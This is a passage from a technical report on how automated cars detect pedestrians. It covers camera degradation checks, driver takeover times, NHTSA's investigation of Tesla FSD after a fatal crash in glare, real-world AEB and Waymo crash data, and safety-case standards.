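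Training on fleet data can reduce misses of people who are visible in the image but unusual, but not of people who can't be distinguished in the image at all. No published count shows how many misses are of each kind. At Level 4, nobody is watching for the people the cameras can't distinguish, so developers who leave out other sensors should have to show that the system is safe without them.

Comparing Waymo's and Tesla's crash records will not show whether additional sensors reduce missed pedestrians, because the companies differ in other ways. Waymo's cars operate without a driver in selected cities with detailed maps, while most Teslas have a human supervising them on all kinds of road. Waymo's cameras also differ from Tesla's, with 17 megapixels and their own cleaning systems. Tesla's software is moving to pure end-to-end networks. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*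 (2026) reports a Waymo executive's view that such networks could not meet his company's safety standard. Any of these differences, or the speeds at which the cars drive, could explain a difference in collisions with pedestrians.

A fair test would vary only the sensors. One team would record pedestrians from a car with all the sensors, then use the same recordings to train one system on the camera data alone and another on all the data, with equal effort and several training runs each. It would set both systems to the same rate of false braking and count the people each detected too late to stop, separately for darkness, glare, fog and close range. Such recording is feasible, since *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* logs the output of a radar and a camera on a test track, alongside the true positions. Tests of complete cars, such as the rain and fog tests described in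 4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, are useful to buyers but cannot isolate the sensors' contribution.

Weißenberg (2026) notes in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* that neither camera-only nor multi-sensor cars reliably recognise unusual situations. Even if a lidar records the shape of a person crawling across the road in detail, the network may still discard it.

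### Slowing down before anyone appears

No sensor discussed here can reliably detect a child who is completely hidden behind a van. The car can still detect the van and slow down. If *D* is the distance at which someone could first come into view, the highest speed from which the car can stop is

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aD*) − *at*

With a delay of 0.5 s, braking of 8 m/s² and a *D* of 8 m, this gives a speed of 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. The table applies the earlier injury formula for an average adult to a person the software first detects at 8 m.

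| Speed past the van | Speed at impact | Risk of serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 48 km/h | 50% |
| 40 km/h | 33 km/h | 21% |
| 30 km/h | 10 km/h | 3% |
| 20 km/h | no contact | – |

Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h along 200 m of parked cars adds six seconds to the trip. It cuts the risk from an unbraked impact from 33% to about 16%, so it helps even if the software never detects the person. Moving away from the parked cars also helps where the road is wide enough. Each extra metre between the car and them keeps someone walking at 1.5 m/s in view for another 0.7 s before they reach the car's path. At 40 km/h, the car travels 7 m in that time.

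*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) presents a model in which a late detection causes an accident only if the driving decisions also fail on the same occasion, so careful driving can make up for some misses. With the parameters used, though, most of the risk came from bad decisions after timely detection, so carmakers should budget for better driving decisions as well as better perception.

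An automated car can slow down near parked cars, which are large and easy to detect, and near schools at closing time, since a map can show where schools are and when they close. Crowds are also a good reason to slow down, because software that has found ten people on a narrow pavement has probably missed another. But a car that slows for every parked vehicle will hold up traffic, and its owner may switch the function off. Designers can limit this by making the car slow only where the gap to the parked cars is small or people are likely to be about.

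Pedestrian AEB acts too late to provide this protection. With driver assistance, the human usually chooses the speed, and the system may hold 50 km/h past a school unless the manufacturer has limited its speed. An assessor can check this without a mannequin by driving the same street with and without a row of parked vans and recording the car's speed and distance from the kerb.

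## Recognising when cameras cannot see, and handing over control

A car can slow down beside parked vans only if its cameras detect them. When low sun, fog or dirt spoils the image, the software may fail to detect the vans, the lane markings and the people all at once, and then nothing triggers the car to slow down. Carmakers therefore add degradation detection, which checks whether the cameras are still producing usable images. If it finds a problem, the car can warn the driver, slow down, stop or remain stationary.

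### How degradation detection works

The simplest checks use the image alone. The software divides each image into tiles, say 16 across and 9 down, and measures the brightness and contrast of each one. If nearly all the pixels in a tile are at maximum brightness, the cause is probably glare. If neighbouring pixels hardly differ, it may be fog or a misted lens. The software can detect mud by comparing successive images, because a smear stays in the same place while the view of the road changes as the car moves. None of these signs is conclusive, since a white lorry also fills tiles with bright pixels and a night sky has almost no contrast.

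A carmaker can also train a network on labelled examples of glare, fog and dirt. Tesla appears to do so, since NHTSA asks in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) for the training data, thresholds and error counts of two Tesla functions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Such a network can have gaps in its training data, just as a pedestrian detector can. Tesla's system does respond to glare at least sometimes, as InsideEVs' *'All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better'* mentions videos in which direct sun on a Tesla's side cameras triggers a "check camera" message although the lenses are clean.

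Confidence monitoring checks the detector's output rather than the image itself. On a clear motorway, the software might normally detect lane markings at 80 m and vehicles at 150 m. If those distances shrink to 30 m and 60 m, visibility has probably dropped. A vehicle that disappears from the tracker without leaving the lane is an even stronger sign.

The software can also compare cameras whose views overlap. If one forward camera detects a lorry and another covering the same stretch of road does not, one of them has a problem. This works well when a single lens is smeared, but badly in low sun or fog, which can impair every forward camera at once. Only a different kind of sensor could then reveal the problem, which is one reason for the dispute over camera-only cars.

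### Why the failure can be silent

If a pedestrian is present but not visible in the camera image, the pedestrian detector responds as it would to an empty road. It produces no box above its threshold, so there is no low score to indicate a problem. If people appear in one image in 10,000 on a stretch of motorway, a working detector that finds 95% of them and an impaired one that finds 10% will both report nothing in at least 9,999 of every 10,000 images. Engineers therefore have to monitor things that are nearly always present, such as lane markings. Even that can mislead, because the markings just ahead of the car may stay sharp when someone further away is no longer visible.

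Even a small patch of glare can hide a pedestrian. In the 1,920-pixel-wide image described earlier, an adult 100 m away is about 26 pixels tall. If the image is 1,080 pixels high, a patch of glare 100 pixels square covers only about 0.5% of it, but at 100 m the patch hides a 6.7 m width of road, nearly two motorway lanes. Low sun also tends to appear close to the distant road in the image. A check that averages over the whole image will miss such a patch, so the tiles covering the road ahead should count for much more than those covering the sky.

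Making the check more sensitive leads to false alerts. If the cameras are impaired for 1% of driving time, and the check flags 95% of that time but also 5% of the remaining time, about five in every six flagged minutes are false alerts. Drivers will soon learn to ignore them.

An assessor testing the visibility check needs recordings of people whom the pedestrian detector missed because of poor visibility, with thermal camera or lidar data to show where they were. The assessor should ask for the share of those encounters in which the check raised an alert early enough for the car to stop. A supplier may instead offer the share of foggy images that the check labels as fog, which is easier to measure but doesn't show whether the alert comes before the detector starts missing people. On a track, the tester can place a bright lamp behind a mannequin and record when the system stops detecting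 the mannequin and when it raises the alert.

### From impairment to braking

After glare hides a person, several things have to happen before the car slows. The check for impaired cameras has to recognise the problem, usually over many images so that a flash of sun between two trees does not set it off. The car then alerts the driver, who has to look up, work out what is wrong and brake.

Researchers have measured how long drivers take to resume control, mostly in simulators. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people travel along a simulated motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h) and asked them to take back control when they were ready. The median time was about 4.6 s for people with nothing else to do and about 6 s for people who had been reading, and the slowest took almost 26 s. The average was about 3 s in the earlier experiments Eriksson and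 Stanton reviewed, which mostly put drivers under time pressure.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when the alert included a sound or vibration, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or other device.

The example below uses the 3 s average for a car travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 m/s) on a dry motorway. The other delays are assumptions that a tester should replace with measurements.

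| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The check confirms that the image is impaired | 1.0 s | 31 m |
| The car issues an alert | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| The driver responds | 3.0 s | 92 m |
| The brakes build up force | 0.3 s | 9 m |
| The car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s² | 3.8 s | 58 m |
| Total | 8.3 s | 196 m |

If a pedestrian is standing in the lane 150 m ahead when glare first spoils the image, the car has about 12 m left to brake and hits them at about 98 km/h. If the driver had been reading and took 6 s to respond, the car would need 288 m to stop.

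The car covers almost half of the total distance while the driver is responding. If the car instead brakes gently by itself, at 3 m/s², as soon as the check confirms the problem, and the driver brakes hard when they respond, the total falls to just under 150 m and the car stops just short of the person. If the car brakes hard by itself, it stops in 98 m.

The system has to issue an alert about 160 m before the hazard to leave enough distance for the last three steps in the table. Many camera systems would not reliably detect a pedestrian that far away even in good light, so the trigger has to be the loss of visibility itself rather than the loss of a pedestrian the software was tracking.

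The simulator figures may not apply to a real driver facing low sun. A driver who has been supervising properly is already watching the road and may respond faster than average. But in most of these studies, the drivers could see the hazard once they looked up. Glare that overwhelms a camera may also dazzle the driver, so the car may hand control to someone who can't see the pedestrian either.

### The death in Arizona

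Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is only a driver assistance system (Level 2). It works on city streets and motorways and relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to existing and new cars in a software update.

On 28 November 2023, several cars crashed in blinding sun glare on an Arizona highway. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, Johna Story, aged 71, got out of her car to help direct traffic around the crashed cars. A Tesla Model Y using FSD hit her at high speed and killed her. CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* places the crash in Rimrock and identifies the Tesla as a 2021 model. Carscoops reports that the Tesla's video shows direct sunlight obscuring the road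 before the collision.

Transport Topics describes this as the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation technology. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled on undisclosed terms without a ruling on how to divide the blame between the software and the driver.

AZ Bike Law's blog post *NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona* argues that sun glare is more of an excuse than a cause, because any driver, human or automated, who can't see must slow down. That is the right rule for driving, but software can follow it only if it recognises that its view is impaired. NHTSA's investigation is about whether Tesla's FSD does.

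### The investigation from 2024 to March 2026

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its degradation detection system the next day. On 17 October, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Story died in one of them, and another injured someone.

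NHTSA sent Tesla its first questions on 5 November, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). Much of Tesla's response is secret. In December, the company asked the agency to keep the marked parts confidential permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their cars. Those parts include Tesla's explanation of how FSD works in reduced visibility and its own assessment of an incident. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version. Outsiders therefore know most of the evidence only through the agency's summaries.

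On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

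In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Such a late alert does little to help because, in the worked example, a car travelling at 110 km/h with one second's warning covers the remaining 31 m before an average driver has responded.

Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The crash that killed Story is the only one of the nine that NHTSA describes as involving a pedestrian. The others still matter for people on foot, because glare that hides a car will usually also hide a much smaller person standing beside it. But without a count of the trips made in glare, fog or dust, nine crashes cannot show how often FSD misses pedestrians in those conditions.

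According to Tesla's own analysis, the update it began in June 2024 might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, though this does not mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, adds that the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original and updated systems, and believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

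Tesla has repeatedly said FSD cannot drive the car by itself and drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, according to an Associated Press report quoted by AZ Bike Law. Tesla also says it has improved the hardware, but accounts of that statement differ. Transport Topics reports that executives told investors in April 2026 that Tesla had changed the cameras on older vehicles. MarketBeat quotes Musk as saying on the call that Tesla "did change the cameras some months ago" and reports him saying that the filings refer to older vehicles. That could mean only newer cars have the new cameras. The investigation covers cars up to the 2026 model year, so the difference matters to owners of older cars.

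### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions. In several of them, it asks for the measurements that an assessor would need for the table above. It wants to know how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area after it first comes into view, how long after that the alert comes, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off. It also asks whether the car brakes or steers before handing over control, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

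Another question is about the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The agency could use these distances to calculate a safe speed. With a 0.5 s delay and braking of 8 m/s², the earlier formula gives a maximum of 78 km/h for a system that detects people only 40 m away in glare, and 52 km/h if it detects them only 20 m away. At 110 km/h the car needs 74 m to stop, even if it brakes without waiting for the driver.

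The agency also asks about "direct photon-counting", which Tesla presented on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA wants test results and a list of the hardware and software versions that have it. The term suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a picture processed for viewing. That could help, because ordinary processing may turn raw readings of 3,900 and 4,000, out of a maximum of 4,095, into the same white. But if the sun drives both pixels to 4,095, the raw readings are identical too and a person's outline is lost, so Tesla would need test results to support its claim that the method eliminates the effect of glare. Raw readings also cannot restore light that fog has scattered.

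In one request, NHTSA asked for messages, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted during the first stage. The agency calls the document "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document is not public, so Electrek's account of what it shows is speculation. The title could fit either an argument for radar or a rebuttal of one.

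In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency asks why. Reducing false alarms would be a good reason to soften an alert, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a driver looking away from the screen will respond later without a sound. Tesla should have measured that delay before making the change. The agency also asks what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the system then missed more real hazards.

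NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe this have little reason to take over in fog. The agency says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could not handle the conditions, or that they needed to intervene.

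Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the questions to 23 September, because Tesla said it needed six more weeks to gather the material. These include the questions on the radar document, photon-counting, the individual crashes and needless braking. The questions on alert timing and detection distances were still due in August. By early December 2026, no recall or closure of the case had become public.

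### Choosing a fallback

Alerting the driver is the simplest response to an impaired camera, and it makes sense when the driver can see better than the system. This is often the case when mud covers one lens, but less often in glare or fog. An alert alone also leaves the car travelling at the same speed until the driver reacts, so a supervised system should start slowing down when it issues the alert.

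Slowing down gradually is also the best way to handle false alarms. If the check mistakes a white lorry for glare and the car eases off from 110 to 95 km/h for a few seconds, the driver is annoyed but rarely in danger. Hard braking for the same mistake could cause a rear-end collision, particularly in fog or low sun, when following drivers also see badly. How much the car slows should depend on how far ahead the system can still detect a person, and the driver should not be able to override the slowing without noticing, for example by resting a foot on the accelerator.

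Stopping is safer for people in front of the car but can endanger everyone in it. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle to other drivers dazzled by the same sun, as the cars that had already crashed in Arizona did. It should pull onto the hard shoulder or leave at an exit if it can, but that takes longer, and the car must use whatever sensing it still has to detect people on the shoulder, such as those whose cars have broken down.

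Preventing the car from setting off avoids all of these problems, because a car that stays parked endangers nobody. This is the right response to a lens that is dirty or frozen before the trip, including for remote parking, where snow-covered cameras have already led to crashes. It does not help with conditions that arise during the drive. A driver assistance system can similarly stay off in fog so that the human drives from the beginning, which is much easier than taking over at speed.

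A car without a driver can't use the first of these responses. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes as lacking permanently attached conventional controls such as a steering wheel and brake pedal. A passenger who saw a person in the road could not steer around them. (The agency's inquiry concerns how Tesla certified the Cybercab, not how it performs in poor visibility.) A remote operator is not a full substitute, because an operator watching video from the impaired cameras would not see the person either.

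A Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop by itself, even if it has lost its forward view. One way is to drive slowly enough that it can always stop within the stretch of road its cameras last showed clearly. Suppose that stretch is 100 m long and the car takes 1.3 s to confirm the problem and apply the brakes. From 110 km/h, it then needs 98 m to stop with hard braking and nearly 200 m with gentle braking at 3 m/s². From 75 km/h, it can stop within the 100 m by braking gently. Someone could still walk into its path after the last clear image, so a driverless car also needs either a sensor that works when its cameras do not or a speed low enough to make a collision survivable.

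Glare is easier to predict than fog because software can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and place. With a map, the car can work out where it will face a low sun, such as after the next bend or at the end of a tunnel, and slow down beforehand or choose another route. For fog and dust storms, the operator of a driverless fleet has to rely on forecasts and reports from other cars, and call its vehicles off the affected roads before their cameras fail.

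## Judging from road data whether a system is safe enough

Crash records show how many pedestrians a system has hit in traffic, which miss rates, track tests and visibility checks can only predict. But these records take years to build up, because even bad drivers seldom hit anyone. Pedestrian AEB has the longest crash record.

### Pedestrian AEB in ordinary traffic

Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared cars of the same model with and without pedestrian AEB. The cars were 2017–2020 models on which the system was optional. Police reports from 18 US states recorded 1,483 pedestrian crashes involving them. Equipped cars had 42% fewer of these crashes per insured year than unequipped ones, but the two groups also differed in their drivers, models and locations. After she adjusted for those differences, the reduction was 27% (95%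 confidence interval: 14% to 38%).

Insured years don't measure how much a car is driven in the dark or in town. Cicchino therefore repeated the analysis with another measure of exposure, the number of times the car was hit from behind by another driver. In Swedish figures from *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025), for example, cars with pedestrian AEB hit 438 pedestrians and were hit from behind 1,361 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without it, the figures were 1,690 and 4,206, a ratio of 0.40. If pedestrian AEB has no effect on how often a car is hit from behind, the lower ratio means it prevented about 20% of pedestrian collisions.

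That assumption may be wrong, because a car that brakes needlessly can be hit from behind. If AEB made such crashes 5% more common, the true Swedish reduction would be about 16%. But the two methods gave similar results in Cicchino's study, 27% and 25%, so any bias was probably small.

Cicchino found no clear benefit from AEB on dark roads without street lights. The odds of a pedestrian crash there were 32% higher with AEB, but the confidence interval runs from 25% lower to 133% higher because only about 70 of the crashes happened on such roads. In daylight the odds were 32% lower with AEB, and the difference between the two conditions was statistically significant. The systems therefore did worse on unlit roads than in daylight, but they may still have prevented some crashes there. IIHS's press release, *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), reports no difference with AEB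 on unlit roads, which is a firmer conclusion than the data support.

Cicchino also found no clear benefit when the car was turning or the speed limit was 50 mph (80 km/h) or more. When those crashes and the ones on unlit roads are excluded, the reduction was 49%. Dark, unlit roads accounted for 36% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2020 but 14% of all pedestrian crashes, according to IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), which asked NHTSA to require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark.

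Newer estimates are lower. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, linked equipment records for 98 million cars to police reports from 16 states. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimates a reduction of 8.5% in injury crashes and 10.0% (1.5% to 17.8%) in fatal or serious ones.

| Study | Cars | Reduction in crashes (95% interval) | Result in darkness |
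|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino | US, 2017–2020 models | 27% (14% to 38%) | No clear benefit on unlit roads |
| Amin and colleagues | Sweden, 2012–2022 models | 20% (10% to 30%) | 17% fewer (35% fewer to 1% more) |
| PARTS | US, 2015–2023 models | 8.5% (3.6% to 13.2%) | No difference by light detected |

Several things could explain the gap between the two US figures. PARTS also counted crashes with cyclists and people on scooters, whom some of the systems may not have been designed to detect. It also corrected for the tendency of newer cars to crash less regardless of equipment. Cicchino's figure may be too high if people who pay extra for a safety feature drive more carefully than others of the same age and sex. An assessor who needs a single figure for cars of this period should probably choose one between 10% and 20% rather than 27%.

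All these figures are far below the 84% to 87% reduction in the risk of death that an earlier study, cited by both Cicchino and Amin and colleagues, predicted for well-designed systems. One reason may be that some drivers switched the system off, which police reports don't record. Another possible reason is that the systems missed some pedestrians completely. In the Swedish hospital data, pedestrians hit by cars with AEB were injured as severely as those hit by cars without it, and Amin and colleagues suggest that the systems either prevented a collision or did not brake at all. But AEB could also have left the mix of injuries unchanged by turning some serious collisions into minor ones while preventing other minor ones.

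None of these studies establishes how well current cars perform at night. In PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), the partners warn that they may have had too few crashes to detect a difference between light conditions. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, published in August 2026, examines driving conditions in more detail but does not estimate overall effectiveness.

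### Waymo's record with pedestrians

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. According to Waymo, they were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, regardless of fault. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance, a reduction of 93%. If the estimate of 93 crashes is exact, the 95% interval for a count of seven (2.8 to 14.4) puts the reduction between 84% and 97%.

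The benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts for the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo's researchers gave more weight to the districts where the company's cars drive most, and added an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that allowance, the benchmark would be about 63 crashes and the reduction would still be 89%.

Whether Waymo's cars appear safer than human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. Across the United States, vehicles killed or injured about 82,000 pedestrians in 2019, or roughly one for every 39 million miles driven. Waymo's rate is also one per 39 million miles, but the national mileage includes motorways and empty rural roads, where hardly anyone walks. On the streets where Waymo operates, the company estimates that human drivers injure a pedestrian about once every 3 million miles. This local benchmark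 is fairer, but the comparison then depends on the accuracy of Waymo's estimate.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, applied the same approach to the first 56.7 million miles. It also found a statistically significant reduction in pedestrian injury crashes. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so others can repeat the calculation.

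IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's researchers decided case by case which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. They found 68% fewer of those crashes than for human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% that Waymo reports for its longer record. IIHS gives no separate figure for pedestrians.

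Analysts also object that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and old cars. Car age seems to explain little of the difference in injuries, since a study with the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all cars and 90% fewer than recent models. Empty robotaxis have no occupants to injure, which lowers the overall injury count but cannot explain fewer injured pedestrians.

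The most important limit is that the result applies only to Waymo's cars on those streets, with several generations of software pooled together. It is good evidence that these cars injure far fewer pedestrians than the average driver there, but it can't be used to judge another company's robotaxi.

### What US crash reports leave out

No one outside Tesla can make the same calculation for its cars. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators drew on a Reuters investigation to criticise the company's claims that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. They object that Tesla compared its airbag crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older.

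Even a corrected version would be of little use for judging pedestrian safety, because a count of airbag crashes leaves out most pedestrian collisions, including fatal ones. Hitting a person seldom sets off an airbag because it barely slows the car. A 2,000 kg car travelling at 40 km/h loses only about 1.4 km/h if it hits a 75 kg adult and carries them along.

The main public source of crash data for other companies is NHTSA's Standing General Order. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. The order does not cover ordinary pedestrian AEB.

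An amendment in 2025 raised the threshold for reporting minor damage. Before that, even an automated car scraping its underside on a car park ramp had to be reported. Total reports could therefore fall after mid-2025 even if safety did not improve. Injury crashes remained reportable, so they are better for comparing years. The amendment also removed postcodes from the form, but NHTSA restored them that September.

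In May 2026, NHTSA published a notice about submitting the reporting order to the White House budget office. According to the senators, the agency described the order as an early warning of defects, not a means of comparing companies. That description is fair because the order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox between 2021 and 2024, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

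Some crashes never enter the data. A severe impact can destroy the equipment that sends a report to the carmaker, and a collision with a pedestrian may be too gentle to trigger a report. Companies also differ in how recently the system must have been in use for a crash to count in their own statistics. If a driver sees that FSD is heading for someone, takes control eight seconds before impact and still hits them, the crash falls within NHTSA's 30-second limit but outside the five-second limit that Tesla uses.

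Tesla also routinely redacts details of its FSD crashes as confidential business information, and according to the senators it is the only company to do so. Without the description of a crash, an outsider can't tell whether a pedestrian was lying in the dark or crossing in daylight. The data leave out near misses too, which are much more common than collisions and could reveal a weak detector sooner. NHTSA could fix the largest gap by making every company report its mileage, split by road type and by whether a human was supervising.

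### How many miles it takes to count deaths

Deaths matter most, but a fleet must drive an enormous number of miles before its data can show anything about them. About 7,300 pedestrians died on US roads in 2023, which is consistent with the 40,901 total road deaths PARTS gives for that year and the 18% pedestrian share in MITRE (2025). Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so there is about one pedestrian death per 440 million miles.

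By the 3/*n* rule, with miles in place of encounters and an average death rate of *λ* per mile, the mileage a fleet needs is

*M* = 3/*λ* = 3 × 440 million ≈ 1.3 billion miles

A fleet must drive 1.3 billion comparable miles without a pedestrian death to show with 95% confidence that its pedestrian death rate is no worse than average. If there is one death, it must drive about 2.1 billion.

A system that is safer than average can also fail this test, so failing it doesn't show that a system is dangerous. For a fleet with half the average death rate, the expected number of deaths in 1.3 billion miles is 1.5, and the chance of none is only 22%.

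The biggest uncertainty is the pedestrian death rate on comparable streets. Pedestrian injuries are several times more frequent per mile on Waymo's streets than nationally. Deaths are probably more frequent there too, though perhaps by a smaller factor because city traffic is slower. If the local death rate were three times the national one, 440 million miles would be enough, instead of 1.3 billion. According to Waymo (2026), its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, starting from the June 2026 total, they would reach 440 million miles in about ten months and 1.3 billion in about five years.

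By then the company will have replaced the software many times. Strictly, each version would need its own 1.3 billion miles. Engineers can reuse some of the evidence if they show on recorded encounters that a new version detects the people the old one detected, but the argument then depends partly on tests again. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistical result on deaths and reports deaths together with serious injuries.

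### Why a crash rate does not measure the detector

A car can have a poor pedestrian detector and a low crash rate, because a miss becomes a collision only if nothing else prevents it. Roughly, for collisions caused by misses,

collisions per million miles = *c* × *m* × *u*

where *c* is the number of times per million miles that someone is in the car's path, *m* is the share of those people the system detects too late, and *u* is the share of late detections that still end in a collision. The last factor depends on the car's speed, on the pedestrian's reaction and, at Level 2, on the driver.

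Suppose two fleets each meet 200 people in their path per million miles. Fleet A detects 2% of them too late, but it drives slowly, so only 5% of those late detections end in a collision. Fleet B detects only 0.4% too late, but it drives faster, and 25% of those end in a collision. Both fleets have 0.2 collisions per million miles, although A detects five times as many people too late. If A's operator sees the good record and raises the speed until 25% of its late detections also end in a collision, its collision rate rises to 1.0 per million miles.

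Road data is even harder to interpret for supervised systems, because a good driver can prevent the crashes a bad detector would otherwise cause, sometimes for years. The resulting safety record depends on the driver, so it doesn't justify removing the driver. Waymo's record similarly reflects its lidars, maps, compliance with speed limits and choice of roads, as well as its ability to detect people.

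Collisions can also happen without a missed detection, for example when a runner hits the side of a stationary robotaxi. To assess the detector, the operator has to count the late detections in the recordings, whether or not anyone was hurt.

### Joining tests and road data in a safety case

Road data come too late to justify the first drive without a human, and tests may miss problems that occur in traffic. A safety case combines the two by breaking the main claim, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use, into smaller claims and giving evidence for each. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready for release, and later uses its crash record to check whether that process worked.

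Missed pedestrians fall mainly under ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers foreseeable misuse and hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough. For example, a working camera may send a clear picture of a crouching child to software that runs without error but doesn't detect the child. No part has failed, but the car may still hit the child. Faults, such as a broken camera or a memory error, fall under the older ISO 26262.

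Under the standard, engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun or an unusual posture, that can turn such a weakness into dangerous behaviour. They test the dangerous scenarios they know of and search for others. When they find one, they can improve the software or restrict its use. They can't prove that they have found every dangerous scenario, so the developer has to argue that the remaining ones are acceptably rare.

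UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the developer must address, and calls for an independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe a miss rate or a number of test miles. A company can therefore follow the standard with a weak target, so an assessor should read the target before the evidence. The standard also requires indicators that show during operation whether the safety case's assumptions still hold.

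Neither standard explains how to get evidence from a neural network whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The German project KI-Absicherung, with 28 partners, worked on this problem. According to Fraunhofer, which took part, networks did not meet expectations such as a detection rate above 99%. Fraunhofer's approach is to find a network's weak points, restrict its use to conditions in which it performs well enough, and add a monitor that checks whether its inputs and outputs are plausible.

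A developer can restrict a system to certain speeds, weather or places, because the system can be disabled outside those limits, but cannot restrict which pedestrians the car meets. If the developer specifies that the detector is valid only for pedestrians who are less than half hidden, the car will still meet a child who is 80% hidden behind a van. The developer then has to show in the safety case what else protects that child, such as a lower speed beside parked vehicles.

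### A short argument for detection at night

Suppose a developer claims that a driverless car is acceptably safe for pedestrians at night on city streets, at up to 50 km/h. With a half-second delay and braking of 5 m/s² on a slippery road, the car needs about 26 m to stop. The claim might rest on four others:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects people in the car's path at least 27 m away | 3,000 recorded night encounters without a late detection | Labellers may have overlooked people in dark images |
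| The car brakes for everyone it detects in time | Track tests in the dark with adult and child mannequins | The tests cover few cars and few situations |
| The car slows down when it can't see 27 m ahead | Tests with glare, fog and dirty lenses | A small patch of glare may escape the check |
| The people in the tests are like those the car will meet | Records of clothing, posture, age and place | Nobody may have thought of the feature that matters |

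The last claim is the weakest, and the first depends on it. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 encounters with no late detection put the rate of late detection below 0.1%, but only for people like those in the recordings. After testing reflective strips and other clothing on a track, Kidd and Spivey concluded that detection software may be too brittle to handle the variation in people's appearance at night.

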